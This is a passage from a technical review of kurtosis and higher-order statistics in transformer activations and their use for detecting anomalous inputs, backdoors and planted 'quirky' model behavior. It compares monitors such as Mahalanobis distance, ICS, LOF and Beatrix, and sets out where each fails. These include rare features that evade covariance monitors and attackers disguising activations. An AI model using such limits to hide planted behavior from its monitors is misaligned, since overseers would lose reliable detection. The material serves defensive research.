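Elhage and colleagues ruled out layer normalization as the cause of the special axes and found strong evidence against rounding errors. The remaining suspect was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports a direct test on a model with 12 million parameters. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent. The test covers one tiny model and one dataset, so it supports the suspicion but doesn't show that Adam is the only cause in large models.

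Massive activations depend just as much on how the model is trained. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model repeatedly, changing one setting at a time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Change to the baseline | Largest value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Loss computed only from position 1,024 on | 38,470 | 10.1 |
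| Twice as much training text | 1,848 | 9.5 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 520 | 9.8 |
| A learned gate on each attention head | 186 | 10.1 |

The largest value varies by a factor of about 200, with no matching change in the quality of the model.

Researchers disagree about what massive values are for. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) explains them as a way to absorb gradient pressure at sink tokens during training. Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers rescale the other coordinates through normalization, and that removing them makes the model worse. When they replaced normalization with DynamicTanh, which acts on each coordinate separately, the final loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216. Sun and colleagues made the same replacement in a larger model and saw no drop in quality. Both groups found that learned gates shrink the outliers without harming the model.

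The choice of optimizer also affects the size of outliers. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six optimizers and found the smallest outliers with Muon and the largest with Shampoo. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon alone does not eliminate outliers, but that combining it with changes to the normalization and embeddings does. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports kurtosis close to the Gaussian value in every layer after changes to both Adam and the attention formula.

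High kurtosis is not a reliable sign that a model will lose accuracy when its numbers are rounded to a few bits, even though this problem made kurtosis a popular metric. Vlassis and colleagues found almost no correlation between kurtosis and the loss of accuracy. After rounding to 4 bits, their 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Shampoo averaged 63.9% on standard tasks, compared with 47.8% for the one trained with Muon.

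### One extreme value in a million

Sample kurtosis can also be high because of a single number. Add one value, $t$ standard deviations from the mean, to a million Gaussian values. Its fourth power adds $t^4/n$ to the fourth moment, and its square adds $t^2/n$ to the variance, so the excess kurtosis is about

$$\frac{3+t^4/n}{(1+t^2/n)^2}-3 .$$

At $t=1{,}000$, the fourth moment rises to about a million and the variance doubles, so the excess kurtosis is about 250,000. At $t=100$, the excess kurtosis is 98. The running example, a feature that fires 100 times at strength 10, has an excess kurtosis of only 0.98.

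*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes activations in Gemma 3 that exceeded 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and became infinite. A single infinite value makes the variance and kurtosis undefined.

A moderate kurtosis computed over many pooled coordinates does not guarantee light tails either. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports heavy tails within small blocks of numbers even where the kurtosis of the whole array was moderate.

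### What each remedy discards

The next table compares several tail measures on a million values along a known direction. The figures are calculated from the Gaussian model, not measured in a network.

| Measure | Gaussian only | 100 values near 10 | One value at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 0 | 0.98 | 250,000 |
| Average log-cosh, at variance 1 | 0.375 | 0.372 | 0.21 |
| Excess kurtosis without the 10 lowest and 10 highest values | about 0 | 0.80 | about 0 |
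| Excess kurtosis without the 100 lowest and 100 highest values | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Level that one value in 100,000 exceeds | 4.3 | 11.3 | 4.3 |

Log-cosh limits an extreme value's direct contribution, but it doesn't protect the whitening step from that value. The value at 1,000 doubles the variance, so whitening shrinks every other value by about 30%, and the average log-cosh falls about 80 times as far as it does for the rare feature. A bounded contrast function therefore also needs a robust estimate of scale.

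Trimming works if it removes more values than there are isolated outliers but fewer than the number of times the feature fires. Removing ten values from each end keeps most of the feature, while removing 100 deletes it. Quantiles involve the same choice. The level that one value in 100,000 exceeds separates the recurring feature from the isolated value, but it would barely change for a feature that fired only five times in the million.

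One can also compare kurtosis values robustly. *Adaptive Layer-Wise Transformations for Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far each layer's kurtosis lies from the median across layers, in units of the median absolute deviation. This stops one extreme layer from setting the scale for the others, but each kurtosis value is still just as sensitive to outliers.

If the background is white, dividing every activation by its length limits any single activation to about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations along its own direction. An isolated outlier then adds no more to the excess kurtosis than the noise floor $d^2/n$, so it no longer stands out from other activations. In 4,096 dimensions, the strength of the rare feature falls only from 10 to about 9.9. The division also helps FastICA converge.

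Normalization does not remove outliers that recur in the same direction. If one token in 4,096 has a massive activation, the direction still has an excess kurtosis of about 1,000 after normalization. The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token of each text, along with delimiters in models where they have massive activations. This loses little, because later blocks receive nearly the same vector for all these tokens.

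Normalization also hides anomalies that affect only a vector's length, as it does for Mahalanobis detectors. A monitor can score length separately, but it should compare tokens at similar positions, or it will flag the first token of every text.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Even a detector with none of these problems would mostly flag harmless inputs if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that one input in 100,000 is harmful, and that a detector flags 99% of harmful inputs and 1% of harmless ones. Ten million inputs would produce:

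| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

The detector raises about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. Catching more harmful inputs would hardly improve this ratio, since the detector already catches 99 of the 100. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%.

A second check with the same error rates would reduce the ratio to about 10 false alarms for each true one, and a third would reduce it to about 0.1, but only if the checks make their mistakes independently. Kurtosis, log-cosh and a quantile computed from the same activations would often be wrong on the same cases, so a useful second check has to use a different kind of evidence.

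### From unusual to anomalous

The same reasoning applies to directions. Liu and Han's audit showed that high kurtosis is normal for an ICA component, so a non-Gaussian direction is only a candidate for inspection. Several kinds of further evidence could show that it is anomalous.

An investigator can measure how often a heavy-tailed direction fires on a trusted dataset of inputs known to be ordinary. Heavy tails caused by massive activations or common words will appear there too. The dataset must be large enough to catch rare features. If a feature fires on one activation in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 activations to have a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once. A direction that fires only on new inputs may still be harmless, since those inputs may include a language or subject that the trusted dataset lacks.

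**Comparison with an earlier checkpoint.** A direction that becomes heavy-tailed only after a particular round of training is more suspicious than one that always was. But tails also change during normal training. He et al. saw their version of kurtosis rise by more than four orders of magnitude, and not always steadily. It is therefore fairer to compare the model with a copy of the earlier checkpoint that has had the same amount of further training on trusted data. Sudden changes can still be informative. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) describes a failed run in which kurtosis became atypical long before the loss diverged.

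Changing the activation along a heavy-tailed direction shows whether the model's behavior depends on it, but a large effect does not establish that the direction is anomalous. When Sun and colleagues (2024) set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%, although these activations are a normal part of the model. Setting them to their averages left accuracy unchanged. It is therefore better to replace the projection with its typical value than with zero, and to look for a specific change, such as the disappearance of one unwanted behavior.

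The inputs with the largest projections onto a direction often show what it responds to, but they can suggest too broad a label. Liu and Han's annotators also looked at middling and near-zero examples when a pattern was unclear, and used test prompts as a further check. One GPT-2 Small component with an excess kurtosis of 33 scored 16.0 in magnitude on a formatted reference to a well-known paper, but only 0.1 on a sentence that gave the paper's author, year and title in ordinary prose. It apparently responds to the format of a citation rather than to research as a subject. A public corpus may contain no examples of a planted trigger, so the investigator should also read the inputs that made the direction stand out.

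## Turning higher-order structure into a score for one input

Kurtosis describes many activations at once, so it can't score a single input. Most methods that use higher-order structure to detect anomalous inputs therefore have two stages. They first use a collection of activations to choose directions or set normal ranges, then use those directions or ranges to measure how far a new activation is from normal.

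### The most improbable component

A simple score from ICA is the largest magnitude among the component values $s_1,\dots,s_d$ of a new activation. With thousands of components, one will be fairly large by chance, so the threshold has to allow for this. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of components, and it is valid even if the components are dependent.

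In the running example, a feature of strength 10 fires on one activation in 10,000, in 4,096 dimensions. Suppose ICA has found its direction $v$ and the other components are Gaussian. To flag 1% of normal inputs overall, each component can exceed the threshold on only a fraction $0.01/4{,}096$ of them, which puts the threshold at 4.71 standard deviations. An input on which the feature fires scores about 10 on that feature's component, so the test detects nearly all firings. Mahalanobis distance detects 11% of them at the same false-alarm rate. Raising the test's threshold to 6.33 reduces false alarms to one per million inputs, and the test still detects more than 99.9% of firings.

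Real ICA components are not Gaussian, though. If each of 768 components fires strongly on one token in 1,000, independently of the others, about 54% of ordinary tokens will have at least one strong component, and a single threshold for all components would flag them.

Calibrating each component separately fixes this. For component $j$, let $q_j$ be the share of activations, counting both the reference set and the new activation, whose values are at least as extreme as the new one's. The corrected score is $d\min_j q_j$, and small values are anomalous. With $n$ reference activations, $q_j$ cannot fall below $1/(n+1)$, so a 1% threshold with $d = 4{,}096$ components requires about 410,000 reference activations, more than a few hundred trusted prompts would provide.

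Calibration also depends on whether the feature occurs in the reference data. If a million reference activations include 100 firings, about 50 of them will be stronger than a typical new firing. The new firing's $q_j$ is then about 0.00005 and its corrected score about 0.2, which is unremarkable. If the reference data contain no firings, the corrected score is 0.004 and the test flags the input. But ICA cannot learn $v$ from data without firings, and a firing would shift each of the resulting components by only about 0.16. The directions should therefore come from data that may contain the feature, such as activations from deployment, and the normal ranges should come from trusted data.

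Another score combines evidence from all the components. If the components are independent, the density of an activation is proportional to the product of the component densities, so a small product can flag an input as anomalous. This score can rank inputs differently from the first, as it does for two points in the Laplace cloud that are both four units from the center, one on an axis and the other on the diagonal. The corrected tail probability is 0.007 for the axis point and 0.037 for the diagonal point, so the first score ranks the axis point as more anomalous. The density is ten times lower at the diagonal point, so the second score ranks that point as more anomalous. Density is therefore a good score for finding unusual combinations of moderate values, while the largest component is better for anomalies that involve one feature.

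### Distance in selected directions

Invariant coordinate selection (ICS), which Tyler and colleagues introduced in 2009, finds directions by comparing two measures of spread. Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen (2016), in *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control*, developed it into an outlier detector. They recommend comparing the covariance with a matrix of fourth moments. For whitened activations $z_i$, this second matrix is

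$$C_4=\frac{1}{(d+2)\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i\rVert^2\,z_iz_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

It resembles a covariance, except that each activation counts in proportion to its squared Mahalanobis distance. For Gaussian data with unlimited samples it equals the identity. The detector works in three steps:

1. Compute the eigenvectors of $C_4$ and sort them by eigenvalue, largest first.
2. Keep the first $k$ eigenvectors, which should contain the outliers if these are few.
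3. Score each activation by its squared length in those $k$ directions alone.

Keeping all $d$ directions gives the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. If the outliers form one shifted Gaussian cluster, the first eigenvector points toward them whenever they make up less than about 21% of the data, which is also the firing rate at which excess kurtosis changes sign.

Archimbaud and colleagues also prove why the full distance deteriorates as $d$ grows. When outliers differ from normal data in a fixed number of directions, the expected gap in squared distance between an outlier and a normal point stays constant, but the standard deviation of the gap grows as $2\sqrt d$. The probability that the outlier has the larger distance therefore falls towards one half, which is chance, although they conclude that it becomes unlikely. In the running example the expected gap is about 100 and $2\sqrt d=128$,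 which gives the AUROC of 0.78 found earlier.

Their simulations used 1,000 points, 20 of them outliers, and the results are averaged over five kinds of outlier. The table gives the percentage of outliers detected in 6, 25 and 50 dimensions, and the percentage of normal points flagged as outliers in 50 dimensions.

| Method | Detected, $d=6$ | Detected, $d=25$ | Detected, $d=50$ | False alarms, $d=50$ |
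|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICS, parallel analysis | 96.7 | 91.4 | 76.3 | 0.79 |
| ICS, skewness test | 77.0 | 78.1 | 70.3 | 0.57 |
| Mahalanobis | 94.1 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 2.40 |
| Mahalanobis, robust covariance | 97.4 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 1.94 |
| PCA | 98.6 | 91.6 | 84.4 | 1.17 |

The first two rows differ in how they choose $k$. Parallel analysis keeps eigenvalues larger than those of simulated Gaussian data, and the skewness test keeps components that are measurably lopsided. In 50 dimensions, ICS with parallel analysis detected about as many outliers as the robust Mahalanobis distance, with fewer than half the false alarms. PCA detected more than either, but the researchers gave it the number of components that worked best in hindsight. PCA also depends on the units of measurement, and its detection rate in 50 dimensions fell to 47.9% when they standardized the variables first.

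Choosing $k$ mattered even more on real data. One dataset contained 88 electronic measurements on 902 parts, two of which customers had returned as defective. Every method found both parts, but they differed in false alarms. The Mahalanobis distance raised 119 and the best version of PCA raised 21. ICS raised none with one component, five with the three components that stood out on a plot of the eigenvalues, and 87 with the 50 that parallel analysis selected. Archimbaud and colleagues say the automatic choices were poor because the non-anomalous data were not Gaussian. The same problem would probably be worse for language models, where ordinary words and phrases produce hundreds of heavy-tailed directions.

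Another of their datasets shows how robust estimates can fail on rare structure. In measurements of 520 manufactured units, one variable had the same value in 497 of them. The robust covariance estimate discards up to a quarter of the data, which can leave the variable with no variance, so the calculation failed. Removing the variable would have avoided the failure, but the two outliers were units with an unusual combination of that variable and another. ICS found both outliers with one false alarm.

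*ICS for complex data with application to outlier detection for density data* (2025) extends the procedure to data where each observation is a distribution.

### Why ICS weakens in high dimensions

The largest simulation had 50 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the eigenvalues of $C_4$ hardly respond to a rare feature. For independent whitened coordinates, the eigenvalue along a coordinate with excess kurtosis $\kappa_4$ is

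$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[\lVert z\rVert^2z_j^2\big]}{d+2}=\frac{(3+\kappa_4)+(d-1)}{d+2}=1+\frac{\kappa_4}{d+2}.$$

In the running example, $\kappa_4\approx0.98$ and the eigenvalue is about 1.00024. ICS finds the feature only because activations where the feature fires have larger Mahalanobis distances than other activations and so receive more weight in $C_4$. But a firing adds only 100 to a squared distance of 4,096, so the extra weight is about 2.4%. ICS therefore has part of the same weakness as the Mahalanobis distance, which it is meant to improve on.

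A rough calculation from random matrix theory shows how much data this requires. In pure Gaussian noise, chance spreads the eigenvalues of $C_4$ by about $2\sqrt{2/n}$ on either side of 1. With a million activations this is 0.0028, twelve times the feature's effect. The feature's eigenvector becomes informative when $\kappa_4/(d+2)$ exceeds $\sqrt{2/n}$, which gives

$$n>\frac{2(d+2)^2}{\kappa_4^2}\approx35\text{ million}.$$

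This is slightly less than the 41 million that PCA needs. It grows as $d^2/\kappa_4^2$, in line with the theory for efficient fourth-order methods. Once ICS has found $v$, scoring is easy because a firing input has a squared distance of about 100 along $v$, compared with an average of 1 for normal inputs.

Variation in the lengths of whitened activations makes the search much harder. If the standard deviation of the squared length is half its mean, the spread due to chance grows to about 0.06 with a million activations. Giving every whitened activation the same length would remove this variation, but it would also make $C_4$ a multiple of the covariance. All the eigenvalues of $C_4$ would then be equal, and ICS could not distinguish between directions. A search for kurtosis along individual directions does not have this problem.

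### Small targets in hyperspectral images

Hyperspectral cameras record a few hundred wavelengths for every pixel. They can be used to find small objects that occupy a handful of pixels, such as a vehicle in a field. The standard method, the RX detector (Reed and Yu, 1990), scores each pixel by its Mahalanobis distance from the background. The higher-order alternative is to find projections with high skewness or kurtosis and look for pixels with extreme values in those projections.

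The rare-feature model gives a rough estimate of how Mahalanobis distance and projection onto the target's own direction would compare on an image of 400 by 400 pixels with 200 wavelengths, where the target covers 16 pixels at strength 10. The target's firing rate is again one in 10,000, but there are about 20 times fewer dimensions than in the language model example. With a threshold that allows one false alarm per image, Mahalanobis distance would catch about half of the target pixels, and the projection would catch practically all of them.

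ICS should also be able to find that direction, since the target's excess kurtosis of 0.98 is well above the noise floor $d^2/n$ of 0.25, and its ICS eigenvalue of 1.005 is just above the level where the eigenvector becomes informative. At strength 7, however, ICS would miss the target, while the pixels' Mahalanobis scores would still be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. So higher-order search has a clear advantage for strong targets, but it can fail completely for weaker ones that a covariance-based detector would still rank fairly high. Real backgrounds also mix grass, road and water, which create non-Gaussian directions of their own.

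### Gram matrices of powered activations

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, take a different approach and look at pairs of coordinates within each input. In an image network, a layer applies many filters, called channels, at every position in the image. If $F_{it}$ is the activity of channel $i$ at position $t$, the Gram matrix of order $p$ has the entries

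$$G^{(p)}_{ij}=\Big(\sum_t F_{it}^{\,p}\,F_{jt}^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For $p=1$, each entry measures how strongly two channels are active in the same places. As $p$ rises, the positions with the strongest activations dominate the sum. For each class and each $p$ from 1 to 10, the detector records the lowest and highest value of every entry among the training images. A new image's score is the total amount by which its entries fall outside the ranges for its predicted class, after adjusting for the typical deviation at each layer.

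Sastry and Oore's detector rejected 97.6% of house-number photographs when applied to a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector rejected 87.8%, even though its settings had been tuned on samples of the anomalies. When the two datasets were swapped, the Mahalanobis detector rejected 98.4% of the anomalies and Sastry and Oore's rejected 85.8%. Sastry and Oore acknowledge that their method does poorly when the anomalies resemble the training data, as with CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

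Orders above 1 helped considerably in their tests, but these quantities are not higher-order cumulants because they don't subtract what lower orders explain. A change in mean or variance alone would therefore alter them. They also involve only two channels at a time. In the earlier example with three coordinates of $\pm1$, the combination $(-,-,-)$ never occurs, but its pairwise products are all $+1$, the same as for the normal point $(+,+,+)$. The two points therefore have identical Gram matrices at every order. A third-order product would distinguish them, since the product of all three coordinates is $-1$ for $(-,-,-)$ and $+1$ for $(+,+,+)$.

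A further problem arises for the activation of a single token, which has no positions to sum over. For positive coordinates, the power and the root then cancel:

$$\big(F_i^{\,p}F_j^{\,p}\big)^{1/p}=F_iF_j .$$

Every order gives the same matrix. Higher orders would add something in a language model only if the sum ran over many tokens.

### Backdoors with a different trigger for every input

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang et al., 2022) introduces Beatrix, which adapts Gram matrices to detect backdoors. It mainly targets dynamic backdoors, in which a generator makes a different trigger for each image. The triggered images then lack the shared pattern that many defenses rely on, and their activations overlap with those of clean images.

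If the normal range runs from the minimum to the maximum, a few triggered images among the supposedly clean ones can widen it. Beatrix instead sets the range for each entry to the median plus or minus ten times the median absolute deviation. It needs only about 30 clean images per class, and it still worked when up to five of the 30 were contaminated. Sastry and Oore's range-based detector was much less robust to contamination in the same test. Ma and colleagues found little benefit from orders above 4.

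They compared Beatrix with SCAn, a covariance-based defense that models clean and triggered activations as Gaussian groups with different means but the same covariance. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of triggered images caught with the share of alarms that were correct. GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign photographs.

| Detector | Dynamic, GTSRB | Dynamic, CIFAR-10 | Fixed trigger, GTSRB | Fixed trigger, CIFAR-10 |
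|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 75.3% | 33.0% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Beatrix | 99.8% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 97.2% |

Half of the test images contained triggers, which makes the F1 scores higher than they would be in ordinary use. On CIFAR-10 with dynamic triggers, the reported precision implies that Beatrix flagged about 4.8% of clean images. At that rate, nearly all of its alarms would be false if triggers were rare.

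The comparison also does not isolate the value of higher-order information. SCAn tests for a difference in means, while even the first-order Gram matrix contains products of pairs of channels, so part of Beatrix's lead may come from second-order structure that a difference in means does not capture. Ma and colleagues report that about 60% of features failed a test of normality, which undermines SCAn's Gaussian assumption but doesn't show that non-normality caused SCAn to fail. Using ICA does not guarantee success either. Activation Clustering, another defense in the study, reduces the dimensionality of the activations with ICA and then splits them into two clusters. Its F1 score for identifying infected classes in GTSRB was 92.5% with fixed triggers and 11.1% with dynamic ones.

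Beatrix did less well on text. In a BERT model trained to recognize toxic comments, it caught 89.8% of triggers made from look-alike characters and 75.2% of those made from generated sentences, with a threshold that flagged 5% of clean inputs.

### Learning the density

A density model estimates how probable each activation is and can in principle capture structure of every order. One way to train such a model is denoising score matching, in which a neural network learns to predict the noise added to its input. This amounts to learning the gradient of the log density, and the length of that gradient can serve as the anomaly score. For a white Gaussian, this length equals the Mahalanobis distance, so any advantage over that distance has to come from non-Gaussian structure.

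Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany (2026), in *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, use kurtosis to decide how much noise to add to each column of a table. The standard deviation of the noise in column $j$ is

$$\sigma_j=0.5\,\big(1+0.33\,(\kappa_j-3)\big),$$

limited to between 0.1 and 2. Here $\kappa_j$ is the ordinary kurtosis of the column, which is 3 for a Gaussian, computed after rearranging its histogram into a single symmetric peak. Heavy-tailed columns get more noise, so the network sees more examples from the sparse regions where anomalies would fall.

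Trained only on normal rows, the method had an average area under the precision–recall curve of 0.627 across 57 tables. The same network with equal noise in every column averaged 0.584, so the kurtosis rule added 0.043. The best competing method averaged 0.594. When the training data contained anomalies, the method's average fell to 0.188, and a filter that dropped low-density rows during training raised it to 0.343.

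Kurtosis helps to train this detector but is not part of the score. It is measured along the table's own columns. In the running example, a feature in a random direction leaves the kurtosis of every coordinate close to 3, so the rule would not react to it.

Using the gradient as the score creates another problem with rare features. If the training data include the feature, its firings form a small separate peak in the density at strength 10. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, however low, so a perfectly trained model would give a typical firing the same score as a background activation. The density itself would be a better score in this case, since it is low even at the top of a small peak. If the training data do not include the feature, the length of the gradient at a firing equals the firing's Mahalanobis distance, which is barely unusual in 4,096 dimensions.

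### Kurtosis across one vector

One can compute the kurtosis of a single activation by treating its $d$ coordinates as the sample. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) uses this kurtosis to detect hallucinations. It computes the activation's kurtosis, length, extreme values and several other statistics at up to 32 layers of a language model. A series of classifiers trained on labelled answers combines these statistics with the model's output probabilities.

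With Mistral-7B, the classifier's AUROC was 0.984 on the HaluEval benchmark, compared with 0.954 for the best alternative, and 0.983 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.851. On TriviaQA, the correct answers came from the dataset and the false ones from a small language model, so the classifier may have partly learned differences in style. No test removed only kurtosis, so its contribution is unknown.

This kurtosis depends on the choice of axes, and a rare feature along a random direction barely changes it. But if the feature in the running example lies along one coordinate axis, that coordinate becomes 10 and the excess kurtosis of the vector rises from 0 to about 2.2, or 28 standard errors. Rotating the activations with ICA first could make this kurtosis a useful score for one input, if ICA has already found the feature. In the model's original coordinates, an outlier dimension can hide the effect.

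## Tests of covariance-based detectors against alternatives

Researchers can plant an anomalous behavior in a language model and compare anomaly detectors on it, since they know which inputs should score highly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer two-choice questions correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose adapted these models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* to compare Mahalanobis distance with scores that do not assume Gaussian data. None of the scores uses ICA or cumulants, so the study tests only indirectly whether higher-order methods would help.

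### Faulty rules for some names

Bob's rules imitate plausible mistakes. When asked whether a city lies in the Northern Hemisphere, the model answers yes for Bob if the city is east of Greenwich. In addition problems, it accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. The detector learns only from Alice's prompts on the easiest quarter of the questions, and must then distinguish Bob's prompts from Alice's on the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation where people can check only the easy answers.

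Mallen and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, at each layer to predict the correct answer from the activation. They joined the probes' outputs into one short vector per prompt and scored it by its Mahalanobis distance from Alice's easy examples. The AUROC averaged between 0.90 and 0.95 over eleven tasks, depending on the type of probe.

The short vector probably helps, because it removes much of the noise that can hide an anomaly in thousands of dimensions. In white Gaussian noise, an anomaly that adds 100 to the squared distance is 1.1 standard deviations above average in 4,096 dimensions, but 12.5 in 32 dimensions. This only works if the anomaly affects the probes.

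These results may partly reflect the names themselves. "Bob" is absent from the trusted data but appears in every anomalous prompt, so a detector can succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts contain four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts contain the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition, and on the other tasks they often made it much worse.

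### Scores that do not assume a Gaussian

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each task, and fitted most of their detectors to activations from trusted prompts only. Besides Mahalanobis distance, they tried the local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000. LOF compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbors' surroundings are. Leaving out a smoothing step, it is roughly

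$$\text{LOF}(x)\approx\frac{\text{average distance from }x\text{ to its }k\text{ nearest neighbors}}{\text{average of the same quantity for those neighbors}}.$$

A typical point has an LOF of about 1, and a point three times as isolated as its neighbors has an LOF of about 3. LOF can detect gaps that a covariance cannot describe. In the earlier example of three coordinates whose product is always $+1$, suppose each of the four permitted combinations is a tight cluster. The combination $(-,-,-)$ would then have a very high LOF but an ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

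But LOF is no better suited to finding a rare feature in high dimensions. In white noise with 4,096 dimensions, two background activations are typically about 90.5 apart. If a feature of strength 10 is active in one of them, the distance rises only to about 91.1.

On Llama, they also tried a normalizing flow, an invertible network $f$ trained to turn activations into a variable $u=f(x)$ with a simple known distribution $p_0$. The density of an activation is then

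$$p(x)=p_0\big(f(x)\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

and a low density marks an anomaly. Johnston and colleagues used a Laplace distribution for $p_0$. If $f$ were linear and the coordinates of $u$ independent, this would be maximum likelihood ICA with Laplace sources, so the flow density is the closest relative of an ICA score in the study.

Two more scores use the entries of an SAE. One is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores covariances between entries. The other counts the entries active on the new input but never on trusted prompts. This count could reveal a rare feature absent from the trusted data, if the SAE has an entry for it.

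### What the averages hide

The next table gives the average AUROCs. The last two columns are calculated from the published results for each task.

| Score | Mistral, all tasks | Llama, all tasks | Llama, five arithmetic tasks | Llama, five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.489 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.556 |
| Flow density | – | 0.581 | 0.659 | 0.503 |
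| Mahalanobis distance on flow outputs | – | 0.737 | 0.993 | 0.480 |
| SAE diagonal distance | – | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.460 |
| SAE count | – | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.477 |

On Llama, nearly every score was either almost perfect (on arithmetic) or close to chance (on other tasks), so the average of about 0.74 does not reflect moderate detection across tasks. Some of the failures are unsurprising, because Llama had not learned to treat Bob differently on every task. But it had learned to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, where Mahalanobis distance still scored only 0.491 and 0.541, respectively.

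LOF's small lead over Mahalanobis distance is also weak evidence that LOF is better. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded tasks on which a model had not learned the faulty behavior, which for Llama include the hemisphere and science tasks. But the published Llama averages match the mean over all ten tasks. Without the hemisphere and science tasks, Mahalanobis distance averages 0.816 and LOF 0.808. On Mistral, averaging the AUROCs of single layers gives 0.757 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.749 for LOF.

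The flow density did much worse than the other scores, but this is weak evidence against density models. The flow was trained on the base model, before fine-tuning, so its density does not measure how an activation differs from the trusted examples. On addition, the density averaged an AUROC of 0.475 across layers, while Mahalanobis distance fitted to the same flow's outputs on trusted prompts averaged 0.994. The outputs therefore contained the information needed to detect the anomalies, but the density did not reflect it. A fairer test would fit the flow to the trusted activations, although a few thousand examples may be too few.

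The largest improvement came from SPECTRE's quantum entropy score, a covariance-based method that also used the unlabeled test activations. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The anomalies made up a large part of the test data, so they could add plenty of variance. A feature that fires on one input in 10,000 would add far less.

### Agreement between detectors

Johnston and colleagues found that the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of LOF and at 0.99 with that of the SAE count. They suggest that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. The correlations don't establish this, because each data point is the AUROC for one task and layer rather than the score of one input. Two detectors could both have an AUROC of 0.8 on a task and make their mistakes on different prompts. Even then, the correlation will be high if some tasks are easy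 for all detectors and others are hard for all of them.

The correlation with a detector that applied LOF to attributions was only 0.60. Attributions estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if each attention head produced its average output. They therefore describe which parts of the model influenced the answer, not what the activations contain. For Mistral on the inference task, which asks whether one sentence implies another, LOF scored 0.957 on attributions and 0.513 on activations. LOF did better on activations in the sentiment task, scoring 0.658 compared with 0.432 on attributions. Simply joining the two kinds of data did not improve detection.

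Another attribution method has produced stronger results on backdoors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measure how well trusted data account for a new input, using influence functions, which estimate how training on one example would affect the model's output on another. They report AUROCs above 0.98 for several kinds of language model backdoor, including cases where attackers had disguised the activations. The planted behaviors differ from Bob's rules, so the figures are not directly comparable. But both studies suggest that using different evidence may help more than fitting a more flexible distribution to the same activations.

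### Differences in the mean

Detection on the quirky models depended closely on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation as

$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of both groups together. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. (The science task was an exception, probably because almost all trusted answers were "true" and almost all test answers "false".) For comparison, a shift of 10 standard deviations in one direction of a white 4,096-dimensional background gives $S\approx0.024$ if the two groups are equally common.

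The detectable anomalies therefore came with a difference in means, which a covariance-based monitor can detect without higher-order information. The study included no rare anomalies and none designed to keep the mean and covariance unchanged. LOF and SAE scores brought little benefit on these tasks, but the results don't show whether they or ICA would help with rare features.

### How a layer moves information to lower orders

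Differences in the mean might be common in trained networks, even when the inputs differ only in higher-order statistics. One possible reason is that each layer of a simple network applies a linear map, which keeps cumulants of different orders separate, and then a nonlinear function, which mixes them.

Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, illustrate this with the function $\phi(z)=z+\alpha z^2$. If $z$ has mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ and higher cumulants $\kappa_3$ and $\kappa_4$, the output has

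$$\text{mean}=\alpha\sigma^2,\qquad \text{variance}=\sigma^2+2\alpha\kappa_3+\alpha^2(\kappa_4+2\sigma^4).$$

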